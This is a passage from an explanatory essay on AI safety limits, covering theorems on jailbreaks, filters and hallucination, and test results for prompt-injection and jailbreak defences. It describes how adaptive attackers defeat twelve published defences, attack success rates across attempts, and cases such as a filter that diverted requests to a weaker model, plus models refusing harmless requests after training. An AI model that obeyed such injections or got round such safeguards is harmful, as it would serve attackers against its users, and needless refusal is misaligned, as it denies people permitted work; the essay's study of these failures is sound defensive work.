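The best-known theorem about jailbreaks comes from Yotam Wolf and colleagues, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Training has given the bad source only a small share, $\alpha$. As the model reads a prompt, the share shifts towards whichever source would have been more likely to produce that text. If each sentence of the prompt is $r$ times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good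 one, the odds in favour of bad behaviour after $n$ sentences are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\; r^{\,n}.$$

Say $\alpha$ is one in a million and $r$ is 10. After six sentences the odds of bad behaviour are about even, and after eight they are 100 to 1 in favour. If further training made the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only three more sentences. The theorem is unsettling because developers have to work very hard to reduce $\alpha$, while the length of the prompt an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$.

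The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be above zero, which is realistic because ordinary training leaves nearly every output possible. The results of Nguyen and colleagues' repeated requests to Llama 2 are consistent with this. The theorem also requires the bad source to stay distinguishable, so that every extra sentence adds evidence. A model that became more guarded as a conversation grew more suspicious might not behave like this mixture, and a limit on prompt length also restricts the attacker. The proof establishes only that a suitable prompt exists, and finding it might be easy or infeasible.

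### Filters that are weaker than the model

If training leaves some risk, a developer can add a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. Sarah Ball and colleagues, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), use cryptography to show that such a filter can fail. A filter usually gets much less computing power than the model it protects, because checking every message with an equally large model would be expensive. The paper proves that for some models, harmful requests can be disguised so that the model can interpret them but the filter can't tell them from harmless messages, since reading them takes more computation than the filter has. Ball and colleagues find similar obstacles for filters that read the model's answers.

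These results rest on standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, as encryption does. They show that vulnerable models can exist, which is weaker than showing that every model is vulnerable. The argument does not cover filters with as much computing power as the model, or safeguards inside the model itself. The paper's title refers to the conclusion that the part of the system that decides what is acceptable has to be as capable as the part that answers.

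Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study filters that rewrite prompts. Their title refers to prompt injection, but the theorem covers any prompt that leads to an unsafe output, which includes jailbreaks. They show that a rewriting filter can't do all of the following:

- treat similar prompts similarly (mathematicians call this continuity);
- leave every safe prompt unchanged;
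- make every output safe.

For example, suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 10, ordered by how harmful the model's answer would be, and those below 5 count as safe. The filter has to leave safe prompts such as 4.9, 4.99 and 4.999 unchanged. Because the filter is continuous, it must also leave 5 unchanged, even though 5 doesn't count as safe.

The failure in this example depends entirely on whether the developer counts exactly 5 as safe. If so, a filter can move everything above 5 down to 5 and meet all three demands. Bhatt and colleagues also prove that some clearly unsafe prompts can get through, but only where harm rises steeply compared with the filter's power to reduce it.

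Continuity is a strange requirement for a security filter, because an ordinary filter passes one prompt and rejects a nearly identical one. Bhatt and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover filters that reject prompts, nor does it cover training, output checks or human review. They verified about 360 theorems with the proof checker Lean, so the mathematics is sound, but it is unclear how many real defences resemble the one in the theorem.

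### What escapes the jailbreak proofs

The surest way to avoid these limits is to use a model that cannot produce the forbidden output. Constrained decoding could restrict the school's homework helper to answering with page numbers from the textbook. Its chance of writing an essay would then be exactly zero, whatever the prompt. A developer might also leave dangerous material out of the training data, but this is less certain because a capable model may work out what it was never shown.

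A general assistant has fewer options. None of these theorems rules out a model that refuses everything, but nobody would use it. Limiting prompt length weakens Wolf and colleagues' result. Ball and colleagues' result does not apply if the filter is as capable as the model, and Bhatt and colleagues' result does not apply if the filter rejects prompts instead of rewriting them. A developer could combine all three measures, and none of the theorems would then rule the system out.

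In a prompt injection attack, an outside program can block a payment to an unknown account without understanding the email that prompted it, though this doesn't make the system safe. The harm from a jailbreak is often in the text of the answer, so blocking it requires judging that text, and no machine-checkable definition of "harmful" exists.

### Facts that appear only once

For hallucination, mathematicians have also derived rates, starting from a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The method uses the entries that appear only once in a record to estimate how much is still missing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the method estimates that about 20% of future sightings will be of species not yet recorded.

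*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies this to training data. It considers arbitrary facts, such as where somebody had lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can deduce from other facts. It assumes that the training data contains no errors and that nobody asks trick questions, which makes the model's task easier.

They also assume that the model is calibrated, which means roughly that its probabilities match how often things occur in real text. If 20% of the facts in real text are missing from the training data, a calibrated model can't put all its probability on facts it has seen. It has to give about 20% to statements it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of those are true, and far more of them are false. With 99% probability over possible training sets,

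$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; s - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, $F$ the number of true facts, $H$ the number of possible false ones and $n$ the number of training documents.

The constant 300 makes the bound uninformative for birthdays when $s$ is 20%. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is $300/364$, or 82%, and the bound is below zero. The bound works for lunches because there are vastly more false statements about who ate what, where and when for each true one.

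OpenAI's 2025 paper has a sharper theorem, which also allows for questions and for answers of "I don't know" in the training data. Under its assumptions, with $N$ training examples, the error rate is at least

$$s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

for birthdays, where $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If $N$ is 100 million and $s$ is 20%, the two middle terms take off about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A calibrated model therefore gets at least 18% wrong. With only a million examples the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%, because the statistical margin is wider.

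### Judging is easier than generating

The same paper connects hallucination to a simpler task. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version that *Nature* published in April, describe it as asking of each statement, "Is it valid?" Imagine an exam in which half the statements come from real text and are true, and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can sit this exam. Let $V$ be the number of true statements and $E$ the number of false ones. The model accepts a statement if it would generate it with probability above $1/E$, and rejects it otherwise. Then

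$$\text{generation errors} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{exam errors} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta.$$

The proof considers the two ways of failing the exam:

1. The model accepts a falsehood. It must then generate that falsehood with probability above $1/E$. In the exam, each falsehood carries a weight of only $1/(2E)$, so the mistake counts at least twice as much in generation.
2. The model rejects true statements. Suppose these make up a share $m$ of real text. A calibrated model gives rejected statements about as much probability as real text does, which is $m$. The true ones among them can take up at most $V/E$, because each has a probability of $1/E$ or less. The rest of $m$ goes to falsehoods. Real text is only half of the exam, so these mistakes cost $m/2$ there, and again generation is about twice as bad.

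A model that would get 10% of the exam wrong should produce errors about 20% of the time, provided that false statements far outnumber true ones and the model is well calibrated. The bound holds whatever causes the exam errors, including the fact that birthdays follow no pattern.

Other errors come from a model that is too simple. In the 1980s, many language models predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to finish "She lost it and was completely out of", because the word "she" is too far back. If half the sentences start with "she" and half with "he", it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that reads the whole sentence can avoid this error, so a better design removes this lower bound.

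### What the hallucination bounds don't cover

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. The theorem doesn't explain errors on facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the capitals of countries, or on facts that follow rules, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala put the titles of published articles in the first group because most appear in several places, so the theorem doesn't explain why models invent references. The theorem also doesn't apply to summaries of a document that the user supplies, because software could in principle compare each claim with the document.

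The bounds also apply only to calibrated models, and developers can give up calibration. OpenAI's paper describes a trivial program that answers questions from a stored list, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated because "I don't know" is much less common in real text. Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated, and later training can make it less so. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

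To abstain reliably, a model has to recognise its own uncertainty, and the theorems don't show that training will teach it to.

Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that, in Kalai and Vempala's setting, a model can't avoid hallucinating just by being badly calibrated if it ever produces a statement that wasn't in its training data, which they call innovation. If at most one unseen statement in 1,000 is true and 30% of a model's output is new, their bound gives a hallucination rate of at least 29.4%, with 95% probability. The model will mostly produce false statements if it spreads its guesses widely, and will almost certainly pick a false one if it puts all its guesses on a single new statement.

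More training data doesn't remove this bound as long as the model keeps innovating. But the result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A model that has read "Anna is Ben's sister" can correctly write "Ben is Anna's sibling" even if that sentence appears nowhere in its data. Under the assumption, that sentence would be no more likely to be true than any other unseen statement. The assumption is fair for birthdays but plainly wrong for anything a model can work out.

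Das and Srivastava tested the idea on very simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and the share of new sentences closely followed the share that judges rejected. But the judges decided whether each text could be a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on a model's answers could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

### Inevitable, but how often?

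Ziwei Xu and colleagues make the strongest claim in their title, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). Their proof uses a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century. They list all the models in a very large class and pair each one with a different question. They then define the right answer to each question as anything other than what its paired model says, so every model gets at least one question wrong. A more careful version of the proof makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

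The argument holds for any computable model, whatever its design or training data. But it doesn't show how often models err. Infinitely many errors can still be a tiny fraction of all questions, and they might all be on questions that nobody would ever ask. Xu and colleagues also count every answer that differs from the right one as a hallucination, even "I don't know". Their theorem is therefore compatible with OpenAI's statement that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. OpenAI's narrower use of the word is more relevant to someone reading a chatbot's answer.

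### What a wrong answer should cost

Models can abstain from answering, but the usual tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular tests examined in OpenAI's paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Give one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and $-c$ for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

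points from answering. Suppose we want it to answer only when it is more than $t$ confident. Answering and abstaining should then be worth the same at $p = t$, so $t - (1-t)\,c = 0$, which gives

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points and should answer. At 70% its expected score is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so it should abstain. A random guess at a birthday would lose almost three points on average. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty at this threshold as 2, but the *Nature* version has 3.) The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%.

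Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, which lets a model adjust as students do when an exam deducts marks for errors. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the stakes, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. Testers can then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more often as the penalty rises.

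The rule gives developers a reason to build models that abstain, but it doesn't make a model's confidence accurate, so a model that assigns 90% confidence to a false birthday will still give it as the answer.

### Existence and frequency

The proofs for the three failures leave developers in quite different positions:

| Failure | Does a proof give a rate? | What escapes | What the escape costs |
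|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Only a trade-off between two errors, when cases look identical | An outside security boundary, or a way to verify claims | Some useful actions need approval or become impossible |
| Jailbreaks | No | Outputs restricted in advance, or a filter as capable as the model | A narrower product, or much more computation |
| Hallucination | Yes, for arbitrary facts and calibrated models | Abstention | Some questions go unanswered |

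A proof that failures exist is almost irrelevant to hallucination unless it also gives their rate. If a model is wrong on one question in a billion, hardly anyone will come across the error. The same proof is more worrying for injection and jailbreaks, because an attacker can search for that one case, but only if the search is feasible. An encryption key, for example, could in principle be found by trying every possible key, but there are too many to try. None of the injection or jailbreak theorems shows that attacks on today's models are that hard to find, or that they will stay easy to find. Only attempts to break real defences can give an idea of how much effort an attack takes.

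## Tests of defences built into the model

Many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection try to make the model, or a classifier attached to it, better at recognising an attack. Each still relies on a neural network to judge text correctly, so none offers the guarantee that a parameterised query gives against SQL injection. Attack success rates on released models have fallen substantially, but the important question is whether those gains hold against more capable attackers.

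### Ranking instructions by source

A model can learn to give text more or less authority depending on where it came from. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, sets out the usual order, with the developer's system prompt first, then the user's messages, then web pages, files and tool results. The researchers trained a model to carry out lower-ranked requests that fit the higher-ranked instructions and to ignore requests that conflicted with them. An airline's assistant trained this way should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it should ignore an instruction on a web page to issue a refund.

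The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, much more resistant to attacks, including some kinds missing from the training examples. It also made the model refuse some harmless requests. Ranking seems to work less well for text from tools. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when an attacker typed an injection directly into the chat, and higher rates when the injection came through tools and outside content.

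### Training on attacks

Developers also use adversarial training on language models, much as they do on image classifiers. They collect attacks that work on the current model, put them in the emails and web pages of simulated tasks, and train the model to behave properly despite them.

Injection makes this harder than jailbreaking does. A model can answer a jailbreak by refusing, but a recruiter's assistant that refuses to read a doctored CV hasn't done its job. It has to ignore one sentence and use the rest. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe several ways to teach this. In the simplest, the model learns to repeat on the doctored document what it did on the clean one. In another, it sees a good and a bad response to the same document and learns to prefer the good one. A third method, reinforcement learning, lets the model try the task and then gives it a score:

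$$r = U \times (1 - A)$$

Here $U$ is 1 if the agent finished the user's task, and $A$ is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. The agent scores 1 only if $U = 1$ and $A = 0$. An agent that stops work as soon as a document looks suspicious scores 0, as does one that obeys the attacker, so the score doesn't distinguish between these two mistakes.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, here "attack" and "harmless". Developers can run one on the user's messages, on the model's answers, or on the hidden states that the model computes along the way. The last kind is often a probe, which takes the list of numbers $h$ in a hidden state and computes

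$$\text{score} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A probe is very cheap because the main model has already computed $h$. That also gives it an advantage over an outside filter with much less computing power than the model. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind with GPT-5.6 to detect help with cyberattacks.

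Anthropic described its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. One classifier checks the user's message, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Both are trained on a large number of example conversations, in many styles and languages, which a language model writes using a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The list might allow questions about household chemicals but forbid instructions for making nerve agents. In Anthropic's automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing use by about 24% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

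A second version followed in January 2026. It judges each answer together with the question, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context. Classifiers that need little compute screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to classifiers that need more. Probes on the hidden states add a further signal. The new system refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

### Marking data inside the model

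ASIDE, the 2025 design that gives instructions and data different vectors, rotates the vectors of all untrusted text by 90 degrees before the first layer. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and replaces each pair $(x, y)$ with $(-y, x)$. Rotation preserves lengths and angles, so the vectors for the words in an email keep the same relations to one another, but each now differs from the vector for the same word in an instruction. The program that assembles the input selects what to rotate, since it can identify which text came from a web page.

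Its designers trained models on ordinary examples of instructions and data, without any attacks. The models became better at telling the two apart and more resistant to injections on standard benchmarks, and were about as useful as before. But the rotation only labels text and doesn't block an injection's influence.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on twelve defences. They chose the attack that looked most promising for each defence. Their automated attackers all worked in the same kind of loop, proposing attacks, scoring the results and using the scores to propose better ones. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

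| Defence | How it works | Aimed at | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks where each kind of text begins and ends | Injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt that an algorithm has tuned against known attacks | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
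| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Injection | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | Injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether a document distracts a model from a dummy task | Injection | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | Injection | 95% |

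The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. A fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as rarely as 1% of the time against the first two defences in the table. Those rates were correct for the attacks in the set, but they gave very little indication of how often attacks designed to beat the defence would succeed.

The results refute the claim that these twelve defences are robust, but the percentages don't rank them, because each faced a different test. The percentages also don't measure how hard each defence is to break, since the attackers had plenty of computing power. A defence that takes a week to break and one that takes a minute could both end up at 95%.

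Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Many of the injections that got past the classifiers looked like ordinary office messages, and a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail. Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are worth using because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

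On a selection of scenarios, the human competitors collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison was uneven, with hundreds of people against one algorithm. But the result is the opposite of that for image classifiers, where simple algorithms beat any human, and it suggests that an automated test of a language model will usually miss some attacks that people can find.

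The twelve defences did not include ASIDE or Constitutional Classifiers, so those may do better. Three of the twelve used adversarial training, and all three failed. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to training on fixed sets of attacks, because adversarial training on images had worked only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned.

### More attacks in training, weaker agents

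A November 2026 study by He and colleagues found that collecting more attacks may not help developers. The researchers compared two published tools that use reinforcement learning to invent injections, both trained on the same 560 tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

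The team then trained agents on each collection and attacked them in three new ways, two of which kept revising the injection for around 250 attempts. They repeated the experiment with a Llama model and with two methods of training. These are the numbers of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
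|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama, imitation of clean behaviour | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen, imitation of clean behaviour | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three cases out of four, but only the first difference is more than a task or two, and even that could be chance. Llama's collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen, so the rates describe known weak spots. The experiment is decent evidence that training on 7,000 attacks can protect an agent no better than training on 4,000. It doesn't show that extra attacks do harm, or that the trained agents were worse than untrained ones.

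He and his colleagues think the attacks were too much alike. A tool that earns a reward for every success will find one trick that works and keep rewording it. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, which are easy to produce. To test the idea, the team had a language model describe the trick behind each attack, then measured how well each tool's tricks accounted for attacks that neither tool had seen. Both tools' scores stopped improving early in the process.

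Their own system, PIPETTE, pays the attacking tool extra for novelty:

$$r_{\text{new}} = A \times (1 - E)$$

$A$ is again 1 if the attack works, and $E$, between 0 and 1, measures how fully the tricks found so far explain the attack. Rewording an old trick therefore earns almost no reward. PIPETTE also trains the agent with feedback on individual tokens, so it can learn which part of its answer went wrong. After this training, attackers who kept revising their injections succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. That is a large improvement, though MetaSecAlign also looked strong until outsiders attacked it.

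Some of the training that lowered hijacking rates also made models much worse at ordinary tasks. Llama finished 40% of 97 ordinary tasks before training, but only about 16% after learning to imitate clean behaviour, the method that had made it hardest to hijack. An agent that rarely finishes anything is of little use to an attacker. Qwen finished 65% of the ordinary tasks after training with PIPETTE, slightly more than the 62% it finished before, so the loss is avoidable.

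### What a hundred attempts reveal

Since late 2025, companies that release models have published attack success rates, so readers can follow a defence over time. In the first of these figures, reported by The Decoder for Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt were independent and had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rate within a hundred would be far higher, at about 99%.

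A simple model fits the real figures much better. Suppose that a share $s$ of the scenarios is vulnerable, that each attempt on one of those works with probability $q$, and that attempts on the others never work. The success rate within $K$ attempts is then

$$s\,\left[1-(1-q)^K\right].$$

If $s$ is 63%, the rate after a hundred attempts, then $q$ is about 7.5%, because their product must be 4.7%. The formula then predicts 34% for ten attempts, almost exactly the measured rate. After fifty attempts, an attacker would have succeeded in nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, and more attempts of the same kind would add very few successes in new ones.

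Three numbers can't prove that the scenarios divide so neatly, and a gradual range from easy to hard might fit about as well. But the flattening means that persistence alone wasn't enough in about a third of the scenarios. The model may have been safe in those, or the attacker may have lacked a method that would have worked, in which case a better attacker would succeed there too.

The success rate depends as much on the setting as on the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, as a person would, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts the rate reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. The last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of the same kind used 14 scenarios. If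 this test did too, one more or one fewer success would change either figure by about seven points.

### Falling rates on a newer benchmark

Claude models did so well on Gray Swan's older benchmark that its scores no longer distinguished them, and Anthropic stopped reporting it. Gray Swan built the replacement with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers. It uses injections that people wrote in public competitions and that worked on many models. Results from the two benchmarks aren't comparable, and the new one has already changed once. Anthropic used 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, and 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, which belongs to the company's line for the hardest tasks.

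| Benchmark version | Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| September | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Within each version, the newer Claude model does better than the older one, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same in July as its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In September, the best model from a company other than Anthropic was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released that month, as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate.

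Opus 5 appears in both versions of the benchmark, and its attack success rate within 15 attempts more than doubled between July and September. The September test used new attacks and ran with Anthropic's misuse filters on, which sometimes passed a request to an older model. Either change could have raised the rate.

All these attacks are fixed texts written to fool other models. The benchmark therefore measures protection against attackers who reuse what has worked elsewhere. Many real attackers probably do this, but the twelve defences had passed the same kind of test before Nasr and colleagues attacked them.

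### The same models against a stronger attacker

In the July card, Opus 5 also resisted every injection in 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on that result. Two additional safeguards were running: one inspects web pages and tool results before the model acts on them, and the other blocks actions that look dangerous. Without them, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, compared with 81 for Opus 4.8.

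Zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2% in similar scenarios. A larger problem is that Anthropic developed the attacks for the September version of this test against Claude Opus 4.7 and then tried them on newer models. An attacker who could practise on the newest model might do better.

Anthropic's coding tests show how much difference the attacker can make. They use Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In September, Gray Swan added a version of Shade that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded against each model when it reasoned before acting. "Probes" is Anthropic's name for the check on tool results.

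| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Attempts against Opus 5 were 34 times as likely to succeed in the later test, although the model was the same. The earlier rate was low both because the attacker was limited and because the model was strong. Even when the models were protected by probes, the stronger attacker succeeded in at least 35 of the 40 scenarios against every model in the table.

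Anthropic fairly calls this a "highly permissive threat model". Shade had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker rarely knows the details of the victim's task and risks detection with every failure. So 91% is a poor estimate of how often real injections will fool Opus 5. But these results show that the model's defences depend on the attacker lacking practice, which cryptographers and the designers of Rust don't need to assume.

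The tests also showed that a safeguard against misuse by the user had unexpectedly made injection by strangers easier. When Anthropic's filter against cyberattacks flags a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the stronger Shade test. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a hijacking. Fable 5.1 may be very resistant on its own, but the test doesn't show how it would have handled the requests that the filter diverted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor ten weeks later, so these results describe a superseded model.

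### How long a jailbreak takes

Testers sometimes record how long an expert needs to jailbreak a model, which is closer to what an attacker cares about than a success rate. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than 7 hours in the second, though a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish a trend. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

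Anthropic has offered rewards for breaking its Constitutional Classifiers. In the first programme, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype was too strict for everyday use. In February 2025, Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week, with eight levels of forbidden questions. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In over 1,700 hours of testing on the next generation, no attack got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

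Some reported jailbreaks turn out to be less serious than they first seemed. When a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5 soon after its release, Anthropic examined the examples. According to SecurityWeek, the company concluded that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an answer can break a rule without helping anyone do harm.

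The largest recent measurement used no human experts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* first covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, in June 2026, and later added Fable 5.1. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four out of five judging models, all from different companies, considered the answer harmful. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

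| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Fixed disguises apply the same transformation to every request, whatever the model replies. They used to be a common way of jailbreaking chatbots. But in almost 47,000 attempts on each model, they worked 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5. Adaptive search, in which an attacking model reads each refusal and tries again, still succeeded on between one in 20 and one in 11 of the harmful aims. More than half of its successes against the two Fable models came in the first round.

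Fable 5's rates are low partly because it returned no answer to 44% of the attempts in the last two rows, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got an answer, adaptive search succeeded about 10% of the time against both models, but Fable 5 was still much more resistant to persuasion.

Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor, so newer models aren't always safer. Part of the gap may come from a change in the attacking model, since the original was out of date by the time the study added Fable 5.1. The study also left out some safeguards that protect the finished products, and nobody has checked a large sample of the judges' decisions by hand.

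The average hides large differences between topics. Against Fable 5.1, persuasion and search together succeeded on about 1% of cybersecurity requests but 46% of requests for psychological manipulation. Against Opus 4.8, they succeeded on 9% of cybersecurity requests. OpenAI has also concentrated on cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Resistance seems to have grown fastest where developers worry most about the damage. That is sensible, but it means a single figure for "jailbreak resistance" is not very informative.

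### Removed, or just more expensive?

A stronger attacker raised the success rate of prompt injection from 2% to 96% against MetaSecAlign and from 3% to 91% against Opus 5. The rate rose similarly when CAISI's team adapted its attacks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If developers had removed the cause of the failure, the success rate would be zero however skilled the attacker was.

Fixed disguises for jailbreaks come closest to an exception. They now succeed so rarely that a person trying a few by hand would almost certainly fail. But they are only one technique, and adaptive attackers can still exploit the same failure. Stack canaries similarly made the simplest buffer overflow attacks fail but left the bug in place.

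Making attacks more expensive can still protect people. If each attempt works with probability $p$ and costs $c$, an attacker who keeps trying will spend about $c/p$ on average before succeeding. On the September benchmark, $p$ for a single attempt was 0.4% for Opus 5 and 0.1% for Fable 5.1, so the average rises from 250 attempts to 1,000. At five cents per attempt, the cost rises from $12.50 to $50, which would hardly deter a criminal who hopes to empty a company's bank account. The formula overstates the cost for a skilled attacker, who learns from each failure.

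Expert time is a more serious obstacle. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon and can't find a jailbreak in 10 minutes may well give up before 7 hours have passed, and few such people have the institute's skills. But automation is reducing the expert time an attack requires. The attackers in the June study were open models of modest size running on local hardware, and they got hundreds of harmful answers from each target without an expert's help.

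These tests don't account for detection. A developer can suspend an account after a run of suspicious requests, so someone trying to jailbreak a hosted model may not get 200 attempts. Prompt injection allows the attacker more attempts. If the victim uses a widely available agent, an attacker can practise on their own copy, using their own inbox, where no victim can raise the alarm, and then send only the version that worked.

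## Tests of security boundaries placed around the model

A practised attacker can still fool the best models, so some defences use security boundaries to limit what a fooled model can do. If the recruiter's assistant can't send email, a doctored CV can't make it invite anybody.

### The confused deputy

The idea is older than language models. In the late 1970s, Tymshare sold time on its computers and let customers run its compiler. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write to a system folder, because it kept statistics there. Norm Hardy recounts in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) that one customer named the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler wrote its notes over the billing records. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only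 the compiler's permissions.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had permissions from two masters and no way to specify whose it was using. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. Customers would have given the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and they would have had no capability for the billing file.

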